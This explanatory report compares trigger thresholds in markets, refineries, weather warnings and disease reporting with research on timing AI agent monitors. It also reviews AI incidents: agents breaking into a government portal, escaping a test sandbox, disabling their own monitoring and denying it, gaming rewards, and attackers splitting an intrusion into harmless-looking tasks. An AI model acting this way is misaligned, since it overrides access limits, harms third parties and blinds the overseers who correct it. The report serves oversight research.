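US exchanges adopted trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day, and have struggled to choose the right level. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges with advice from trading firms, describes how the levels changed. The first halt came in October 1997 after a fall of 4.5%. When trading resumed, a further fall closed the market for the day. Officials decided that the levels were too low, and the exchanges raised the first one to 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010,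 the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and rebounded without setting off a halt. The exchanges then lowered the first level to 7%, with a second 15-minute halt at 13% and closure for the day at 20%.

On 1 January 2016, China introduced a rule with lower levels. A 5% move halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The market reached both levels on the first trading day and again three days later, and the authorities suspended the rule from 8 January. A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

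| Date | First halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7%, four minutes after opening | Lowest point −8.0%, close −7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 7%, five minutes after opening | Lowest point −9.6%, close −9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7%, one second after opening | Lowest point −12.2%, close −12.0% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 7%, early afternoon | Lowest point −9.8%, close −5.2% |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, early afternoon | 7% within seven minutes of reopening |
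| China, 7 January 2016 | 5%, 12 minutes after opening | 7% about a minute after reopening |

The working group concluded that the American halts had calmed the market without causing harm. After each one, every share in the S&P 500 index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending, and price quotes became about as stable as on other turbulent days that spring. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and markets can also settle without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group and found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, but that trading volume rose and more buyers came forward for the hardest-hit shares.

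The halts may also have been false alarms. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen finds no obvious signs that the market was breaking down as it approached the limit in March 2020. Prices were falling because a pandemic had made companies worth less. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not rely on price alone.

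### Whether traders sell faster as a halt nears

Traders who fear that a trading halt will soon stop them from selling may rush to sell first, which can bring on the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. If it occurs, the trigger helps cause the event it is meant to detect.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues provide the best-controlled Chinese evidence in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They compared the four days of the rule with an earlier period in which the index also moved far enough to have set off a halt if the rule had existed. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the limit, but only while the rule was in force. They found no such change in ordinary volatility or in the chance of a further price fall.

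Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, examined more than 30 million observations of individual shares and did find that prices tended to fall further near the limits. This effect was stronger for the day-long halt than for the 15-minute one, as one would expect if traders feared being locked in. But both studies depend on two days of crashes under a rule that was new to traders.

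American evidence is more mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which investors demand lower prices before a halt because they will have to hold their shares through it. In futures data from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a halt, which fits the model. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, however, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020.

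The working group also found no magnet effect at 7%, and based this partly on the fact that prices kept falling after the market reopened. That is weak evidence, because the effect concerns behaviour before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. The 13% level offers a slightly better test, since the index came within a percentage point of it on 16 March and then turned back, but this is a single case. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found mixed results across the field and noted that market-wide halts are too rare to study easily.

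South Korea has recently had many more trading halts. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down more than 8% for a full minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The one-minute condition prevents a halt over a momentary dip. By late June, five of the eleven such halts in the market's history had occurred in 2026, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the exchange ordered its tenth halt of the year on 6 November.

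Korea also has a milder first step, the "sidecar", which suspends computerised program trading for five minutes. Money Today (2026) counted 43 on the KOSPI in 2026 up to 29 July, compared with 60 from 2000 to 2025. On two consecutive days that month, losses deepened after a sidecar and a full halt followed. Critics quoted by The Korea Times (2026) argue that traders hurry to place orders before the sidecar takes effect. The counts alone cannot confirm this, because a more volatile market would trigger more sidecars even if nobody reacted to the rule. They do show that a threshold chosen for rare emergencies can be crossed routinely when conditions change.

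### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it with flammable liquid. A gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2007 that the refinery's low injury rate had misled BP about the danger. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state, criticized BP's management of its five US refineries on similar grounds. Injury rates mostly count common accidents, such as falls and cuts, after they happen. A refinery can prevent these with handrails and gloves while its gauges and relief systems deteriorate, so its injury rate provides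 hardly any evidence about the risk of a major accident.

More relevant signs were available. The same vent system had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and operators had let the liquid rise too high in most of the tower's recent start-ups. Each event could have led to an explosion, but none raised the injury rate.

At the Board's urging, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for process safety indicators in 2010, Recommended Practice 754. It sorts events into four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading:

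1. **Serious releases.** A plant loses control of a hazardous material, with consequences such as a death, a damaging fire or a release above a set quantity.
2. **Smaller releases.** The thresholds are lower, and the consequences are less severe.
3. **Challenges to safety systems.** A pressure-relief valve opens, for example, or a process goes outside its safe operating limits.
4. **Weaknesses in routine safety work.** Examples are overdue inspections and unfinished training.

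Companies can compare the first two tiers across the industry because the definitions are the same everywhere. Each site chooses its own measures for the two lower tiers. Serious releases are too rare at a single site to reveal a trend, so managers need these lower-tier measures to notice that protection is weakening.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, doubts that distinguishing leading from lagging indicators is much use. In *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009), he argues that the Baker panel and the British safety regulator used the two terms inconsistently. A small gas leak is a lagging indicator of a failed seal and a leading indicator of an explosion. Hopkins would rather ask whether a measure shows how well the controls against a particular hazard are working, and whether the events are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate.

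This is a better test for Texas City, where the injury rate was a poor measure because it tracked the wrong hazard. An early measure of slips and falls would have been no better. But timing still matters in deciding when to stop, since even a perfect count of explosions would come too late. Early measures are also easier to manipulate, because a manager can mark an inspection as complete without doing it properly, while an explosion is very hard to hide.

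The indicators are not triggers either. Under the standard, a site could record more relief-valve openings each month and keep operating.

### Tornado warnings and false alarms

A public warning also depends on people choosing to obey it. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that residents will learn to ignore them.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined whether tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 caused more casualties in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They did not measure behaviour, so they could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Areas with many false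 alarms may also differ in ways that the statistics did not capture.

Surveys conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Dow and Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after Hurricane Fran in 1996 and found that a false alarm for another hurricane two months earlier had little influence on whether they left home. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in US counties with more false tornado alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link.

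In both tornado surveys, people's estimates of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so it is less plausible that residents count false alarms and discount warnings accordingly. False alarms might still reduce trust in less conscious ways, or make local officials and broadcasters less insistent. The casualty study is stronger evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, but how they do so remains uncertain.

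Reducing false alarms usually means missing more storms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have raised their threshold for warnings, so they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons thinks the change has merit. Yet the 2009 study estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affect casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. Better radar could both reduce false alarms and give people more notice.

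More notice of a tornado does not always help. Simmons and Sutter found that 10 to 15 minutes' notice reduced deaths the most, possibly because people who wait longer than that decide the warning was false and leave shelter.

Better wording may make warnings more effective when forecasts can't be improved. In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided each night whether to salt roads against ice. They were less inclined to follow advice that had often proved wrong, but slightly reducing false alarms made no clear difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved their trust in the advice and their decisions.

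### Diseases that require notification after one case

The International Health Regulations require World Health Organization (WHO) member states to notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe this obligation as automatic and use it as a model for reporting AI incidents.

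One case is enough because each of these diseases can spread quickly and is either very rare or new to humans. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so a confirmed case would mean that the virus has escaped from a laboratory, someone has released it, or it has survived undetected. A laboratory test can confirm the case while there is still time to protect everyone the disease has not reached.

The rule also gives officials less room to delay. A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism, so it has a reason to wait for more cases if it can choose when to report. Notification takes fairly little effort and does not oblige anyone to close a border.

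A list can cover only known diseases. For other events, the regulations require governments to assess whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it may spread internationally and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. A government that answers "yes" to any two of these four questions must notify. The counting rule resembles that of a reactor trip, but the answers depend on judgement, and a reluctant government can be too cautious about answering "yes". COVID-19 fell under this weaker part of the system when it first appeared because it was not on the list.

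### Where each type of trigger did well

Automatic stops triggered by physical measurements worked well when engineers knew which quantity would cause the damage and the stop took effect before that quantity reached a harmful level. They also needed independent equipment at every stage, including the final switch, as the stuck breakers at Salem showed.

Stops based on losses that had already occurred worked better when the threshold was far outside normal movements and far from the next, harsher one. The first two American thresholds were six percentage points apart, compared with two for the Chinese ones. American exchanges also rehearse their halts several times a year, while Chinese traders first experienced theirs during a crash.

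Leading indicators were most useful when they measured the controls meant to prevent the specific harm and someone had to act on them. Public warnings worked best when they gave people enough time to take shelter but not so much that they gave up waiting. False alarms probably made the warnings less useful. Notification after a single case is appropriate when the event is almost always harmful, a test can confirm it, and the required response is mild.

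Unlike the pressure in a reactor, traders can react to an approaching limit, and they may sell because a halt is near. An AI developer approaching a threshold that would stop its work has a similar motive to rush through a release or a training run first. A wide gap between a mild first measure and a full stop would weaken that motive, as would a short stop with clear conditions for resuming.

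## Experiments on when to interrupt an AI agent

At each step, an AI agent proposes an action, such as a command or a web request, and receives the result. A monitor, often another language model, can read each proposed action before it runs and either let the agent continue or interrupt it. To test the monitor's timing, researchers mark the step at which a recorded run goes wrong, or the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. They then replay the run to the monitor one step at a time and note when it first raises an alert.

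### Why accuracy hides lateness

Suppose a company asks an agent to move customer records to a new database, and the agent takes six steps:

1. It lists the tables in the old database.
2. It copies the records.
3. It searches the settings files for an administrator password.
4. It logs in with that password, although nobody has authorised this.
5. It deletes the old database, which has no backup.
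6. It reports that the move is complete.

One monitor raises an alert at step 1, a second at step 4 and a third at step 6. A test that checks only whether a monitor flagged the record would mark all three as correct, even though the first reacted to an ordinary action that a harmless run would also contain and the third reacted after the database was gone.

Two papers measure timing differently. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks the first step that goes beyond what the task allows, which is step 4 here. Its main measure is the share of correctly flagged runs in which the first alert comes at that step or within the next three. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points: the first visible sign of risk (step 3), the violation (step 4) and the last step at which stopping prevents the harm (step 5). It counts an alert as timely if it comes at that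 last step or the one before, early if it comes sooner, and missed if it comes later or never.

| First alert | Accuracy over the whole record | StepShield | StepSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Correct | Premature | Early |
| Step 4 | Correct | In time | Timely |
| Step 6 | Correct | In time | Missed |

The two measures give opposite results for the third monitor because StepShield's window is measured in steps, regardless of when the damage happens. The window can also be too long to identify late alerts in short runs. Felicia and colleagues drew each run's length at random from 3 to 20 steps and placed the violation anywhere from the second step to the second-to-last. In about 44% of these runs, three steps or fewer remain after the violation, so no alert from that point on can count as late.

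### Alerts that come too early

StepShield contains 9,429 records of coding agents. Its creators collected 127 patterns of misbehaviour from their own work with deployed agents, security databases and public incident reports. Language models then wrote pairs of records for the same task, one in which the agent does the job faithfully and one in which it goes wrong at a chosen step, for example by sending secrets to an outside server. The main test used 216 records, half of them harmful, built from patterns that had not been used to develop the monitors.

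| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Correct flags inside the window | Average first alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 5.0 steps before the violation |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 5.3 steps before |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 0.4 steps before |
| Text patterns, then the model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 2.7 steps before |

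The text patterns caught most of the harmful runs, but their timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would put 24% of alerts inside the window. More than three-quarters of the pattern matcher's correct flags came before the violation, on harmless code, so at most about 2% came too late. Felicia and colleagues call this poor timing the "Forensics Trap", though the name suggests alerts that arrive after the damage. Of the language model's 103 correct flags, about 92 fell inside the window, 7 came before the violation and 4 after the window closed.

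Late flags were a bigger problem in a larger set of 1,278 records used for follow-up tests. There the language model flagged only 62% of the harmful runs. Of those correct flags, 59% came within three steps after the violation and 91% within ten. The share within three steps fell from 71% in runs of up to 8 steps to 47% in runs of 15 or more.

The language model's false-positive rate also rose, from 5.6% on the smaller set to 36.4% on the larger one. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set the fairer test because the larger one reuses the templates from which they developed the detection patterns. This reuse explains why the pattern matcher raised fewer false alarms on the larger set. It is less clear why the language model did so much worse there, and an operator would be unwise to rely on the 5.6% rate.

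*SafetyDrift* (2026) also found that a language model often raised false alarms. The model caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. When it could also see the three latest steps, it caught 57.9% of violations but flagged 47.1% of safe runs. A much simpler statistical model of how runs move from one state to the next caught 94.7% of violations, with 11.8% false positives and an average of 3.7 steps' warning.

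Some premature alerts come from how researchers label training data. If they label every step of a failed run as bad, the monitor learns to flag ordinary early steps that also occur in successful runs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reduced needless stops by labelling steps as bad only from the decisive mistake onwards. Waiting slightly longer would prevent other false alarms. The monitor in *AgentForesight* (2026) raised false alarms on only 4 of 169 safe runs. In one of those four, an agent checking a sum reached a wrong answer at step 12 and corrected it at step 13.

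### What it costs to stop in time

Gu and colleagues trained their monitor, StepSafe, to choose among continuing, asking for clarification and stopping. Before the first sign of risk, training rewards only continuing. Between that sign and the violation, it rewards asking more than stopping, except at the last step where the violation can still be prevented, when it rewards only stopping. The monitor therefore learns a kind of two-step trigger, with asking as the milder first step.

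The tests of StepSafe used 4,033 records from five benchmarks. The timing test used 1,260 unsafe records in which the agent had taken at least one action before the harmful one. The smaller version of StepSafe, with 4 billion parameters, intervened on time in 59.1% of these, at least two steps sooner than necessary in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%. It would therefore have prevented the harm in almost 79% of them.

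The monitor also interrupted 20% of the safe records. A version with 8 billion parameters missed only 10.9% of the unsafe records in the timing test but interrupted 25% of the safe ones. Other monitors had much worse tradeoffs. ShieldAgent stopped all but 4.7% of the unsafe records in time but interrupted 65% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of the unsafe records but only 24.4% in time, so more than two-fifths of its correct detections came too late to help.

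Gu and colleagues gave StepSafe a larger reward for letting harmless work continue. Interruptions of safe records fell from 20.0% to 15.7%, but the share of unsafe records it failed to stop in time rose from 27.6% to 32.4%. If half of all runs were unsafe, the new setting would prevent about as many needless interruptions as it would add missed unsafe runs. If 1 in 1,000 were unsafe, it would interrupt about 43,000 fewer safe runs in every million runs and fail to stop 48 more unsafe ones in time. In that case, it would be the better choice unless one missed unsafe run did more damage than about 900 needless interruptions.

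No monitor can tell a dangerous run from a safe one before the two differ. Gu and colleagues' training data includes 512 pairs of safe and dangerous runs that are identical up to the violation, so an alert on any earlier step would stop both. Real runs seldom match so exactly, but waiting usually provides better evidence. In *JANUS* (2026), the monitor missed 28% of attacks when given the first quarter of each record, 17.5% when given half, and 7.2% when given the whole record. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best model scored 80.3 out of 100 on complete records and 64.4 on partial ones, in which the unsafe runs ended just after the first risky action.

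Another approach is to set an acceptable false-alarm rate first and then detect as much as possible within it. Like CUSUM, *E-valuator* (2025) accumulates evidence from step to step, but its evidence is that a run will fail. Designers set the alert threshold to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. *Learn then Bet* (2026) uses a similar limit on errors to stop coding agents that are likely to fail. This reduced the text the agents processed by 34%, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. That rate may be acceptable when a needless stop loses only one attempt at a bug fix.

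### Predicting harm from the first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict harm before a chat model writes any harmful text. Its detector reads the model's internal activity just after the first token and estimates whether the finished response will be harmful. It applies to single responses, not to an agent's actions. Simple classifiers pick out the internal values that best separate harmful from harmless responses. The method then averages values that tend to vary together, and a small neural network turns the averages into a probability. A probability of 50% or more counts as a warning.

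The researchers tested the detector on two models' answers to prompts from five safety benchmarks. They report accuracy and F1, a score that reflects both false positives and false negatives, but not the separate rate of each. On one benchmark, HarmEval, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B imply that ForeSight flagged about 11 of 52 safe responses and missed about 7 of 34 harmful ones, roughly one in five of each.

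High accuracy can mean little when harmful responses are rare. On the same benchmark, ForeSight and a comparison detector that apparently never raised a warning were both 98.9% accurate for the model Qwen3-8B. The scores are consistent with a test of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, in which ForeSight caught the harmful response and raised one false alarm.

The detector's false positives typically came from alarming questions that the model went on to answer safely, so the early signal partly reflects the question. The misses were more varied and included harmful answers that also contained warnings or disclaimers. Both kinds of error would probably be more common in use, because Wang and colleagues excluded responses on which three judge models disagreed, about a quarter of Llama's. The detector also did considerably worse on benchmarks it had not been trained on.

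Such an early forecast is still useful if acting on it causes little disruption. In a small trial, the researchers had the model try a different first token after a warning, and 17 of 25 previously harmful responses became safe. A false alarm in this setup adds a fraction of a second, so a false alarm rate of one in five might be tolerable.

### From error rates to alerts per day

| Monitor | What it gains in time | Safe cases it interrupts |
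|---|---|---|
| Felicia and colleagues, language model | 89% of correct flags within three steps of the violation | 5.6% of runs (36.4% on the larger set) |
| *SafetyDrift*, statistical model | 3.7 steps' warning on average | 11.8% of runs |
| Gu and colleagues, smaller model | Stops 79% of unsafe runs before the harm | 20% of runs |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama on HarmEval | Catches about 79% of harmful responses at the first token | About 21% of responses |

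The monitors that try to act before a violation interrupt more safe cases than a monitor that mostly reacts afterward does in its best result. However, the tests used different data, and using the 36.4% figure could reverse the order.

Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 5.6%, would produce many false alerts in a large service. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The 999,000 safe tasks would set off about 56,000 false alerts a day. The monitor would also catch 954 of the 1,000 dangerous tasks, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. In StepShield's test mix, where 8.1% of runs are harmful, about 60% of alerts would be real.

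Someone has to check each alert before dismissing it. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 600 people a full working day. Felicia and colleagues also tried o4-mini, which flagged only 0.9% of safe runs. That rate would reduce the false alerts to about 9,000, but o4-mini missed 12% of harmful runs, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar trade-off in checking its coding agent's actions on real work. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, requiring the second check raised the share of these that were missed from 6.6% to 17%.

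The 0.4% false-block rate applies to single actions, while the rates in the table apply to whole runs or responses. If errors are independent, a task with 50 checked actions has about an 18% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent try a safer approach after a block. The agent stops and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

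Sending more decisions to people might not make the service safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real systems at risk, but the decline is consistent with the concern that frequent alarms wear people out.

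### How far the benchmark results carry over

Danger is much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that a monitor at OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of internal coding agents in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than 1 per 10,000 records, and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. A monitor with a 5.6% false-positive rate would have raised more than half a million false alerts on 10 million safe records.

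So few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic.

Error rates also change with the kind of task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of Anthropic's check in which the testers varied how clear the instructions were and how much damage they could cause. The check blocked 19.8% of harmless actions and missed 81% of dangerous ones, compared with the 0.4% and 17% that Anthropic had found. A monitor therefore needs to be measured on the operator's own traffic before the operator decides what an alert should trigger.

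The timing results also depend on who decides when a run became harmful. StepShield's reviewers agreed closely on the step, but they had also written the paper. The language models that wrote its records were told to go wrong at a particular step, which may make the shift to harmful behavior clearer than it would be with a real agent. For StepSafe, one language model marked the steps after reading the whole record, and a second checked its work. Gu and colleagues found that, for most monitors, nearly all detections were timely. That is good evidence that the labels do not place the harm too early, but labels that placed it too late would pass the same check and make the monitors look more timely than they were.

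The replayed tests cannot show how an agent would respond to being stopped, because its recorded actions stay the same whatever the monitor does. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make a monitor's error rates in tests a poorer guide to its performance in use.

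## What incidents with deployed AI systems show about the timing of detection

Replaying records can show when a monitor would have raised an alert, but not whether anyone would have read it. In a real incident, someone also has to confirm what happened, stop the system and tell the people affected. The table gives the dates of these steps for five incidents. The first three happened during companies' internal work or tests, and the last two involved products that outsiders were using.

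| Incident | First sign | Confirmed | First response | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026: the agent tries to get non-public data from another agency | By 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI reports the flaw | Agency on 10 September, public on 24 September |
| Claude models break into real systems during security tests | January 2026: a model in a supposedly sealed test reaches the internet | 24 July (three cases), August (a fourth) | 23 July: Anthropic stops its security tests | Victims from 27 July, public on 30 July and 9 September |
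| OpenAI agents weaken their own monitoring | Early October 2026: agents switch off alerts and remove a monitor | By 20 October | By 20 October: OpenAI works on stronger protection | Public on 20 October |
| A state-backed group spies on companies and governments through Claude Code | Mid-September 2025: suspicious account activity | Over the next ten days | The same ten days: Anthropic bans accounts | Victims and authorities during the investigation, public on 13 November |
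| A ChatGPT user who had described violence carries out a school shooting | June 2025: automated tools flag the account | 10 February 2026: the attack | June 2025: OpenAI bans the account | Police after the attack, public later that month |

### Signs that nobody was reading

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue based on published reports, records that the agent got past repeated access blocks and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI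 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The public learned of an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, which its security team had documented by 12 August during a review of billions of past runs. The company took at least another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The government announced the breach on 24 September, and the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

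A trigger tied to confirmed harm could not have stopped this agent, whose run had ended weeks earlier. It could have reduced the danger, because the flaw was apparently still open when Services Australia's staff confirmed it on 15 September. For about four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. A rule requiring notice within a few days would have placed very little burden on the company. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it had botched the handling.

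The earliest sign was the failed attempt on the first agency. Agents often run into blocked pages, so stopping at every refusal would interrupt a lot of harmless research. A narrower trigger, such as a second attempt to get around a block on a government site, would fire less often, and a false alarm would only delay a report on medical spending. It might also have protected other agencies. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

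Anthropic's security tests offered a much clearer signal. Its Claude models were solving capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Any contact with the internet is a fault in a test that is meant to be sealed, whatever the model intends, so a trigger for such contact would produce few false alarms. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to respond.

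But Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of such records afterwards. It began a full review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two victims that staff managed to reach had noticed anything, so if intervention had depended on a victim's complaint, it might never have happened.

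The fastest response came from an outside party, the public software library PyPI. In one test, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, whose automatic security removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it.

The models' written reasoning also contained early signs. Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs, and in each it eventually identified the target as real and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Network traffic is a better trigger than a model's reasoning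 because it is harder for the model to fake.

When a test requires internet access, traffic alone does not show that a model has done something unauthorised. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet when the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A monitor in that test would have needed information about which targets were allowed.

Acting late was disruptive. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused security tests of unreleased models and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, some of them beyond the end of August. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had acted on an early sign, discarding three days of training after a model in training was found to be gaming its rewards and had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.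 The two steps addressed different problems, so the losses are not directly comparable, but three days of training was a small setback. The usefulness of early signs also depends on the people who check them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, leaving flawed ones in use for longer.

### When an agent turns off the alarm

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in early October in which agents doing routine coding work at OpenAI weakened the systems meant to catch their misbehaviour. On 3 October, an agent making a repair disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor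 from a program it was migrating and then denied doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

Neither case caused any known damage, so a trigger that requires confirmed harm would not have fired. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not class the cases among its most severe. That is reasonable if severity measures damage already done. But a trigger based only on past damage would give too little weight to disabling a monitor, which makes later damage harder to see.

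OpenAI could set an early trigger here with little disruption by treating a monitor that stops reporting as an alarm and requiring a person's approval before an agent changes monitoring settings. Engineers change these settings for ordinary reasons, so most pauses for approval would be unnecessary, but each might delay a coding job by only a few minutes. The check has to be independent of the agent, since one of these agents gave a false answer about its own work. It does not need to establish a motive, because the loss of monitoring is the same whatever the cause. OpenAI has suggested "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reported in October that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps.

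### Attackers who resemble ordinary customers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive testing and divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

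Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. If it had waited for confirmed theft, the attackers would have continued until a victim noticed, and some victims might never have noticed. But banning every suspicious account immediately would cut off some legitimate security testers, who send many of the same requests to find flaws before criminals do. A ban can also tip off an attacker, who may open new accounts before investigators know whom to warn.

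This makes waiting more useful than it was in the security tests, where Anthropic controlled the machines and already held the records. A middle course is to block the dangerous commands and keep watching the account. The attacker's records are still imperfect evidence of harm, because Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work. Investigators had to check its claims of success against the victims' systems.

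### A warning below the threshold for telling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for descriptions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported after the attack that OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

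OpenAI therefore acted on an early sign, but a ban had little chance of preventing an attack. It does not alert anyone who can check on the user, and the company can no longer see the user's conversations on that account. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. A trigger that required confirmed harm would have fired only after the shooting, which is when OpenAI contacted the police.

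Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. It would have reached the police about eight months before the attack, when there may not yet have been a plan to discover. Officers had already visited the home over mental-health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. The referral might not have changed their response, or it might have helped them see a pattern, since neither OpenAI nor the police had access to both the conversations and the police records.

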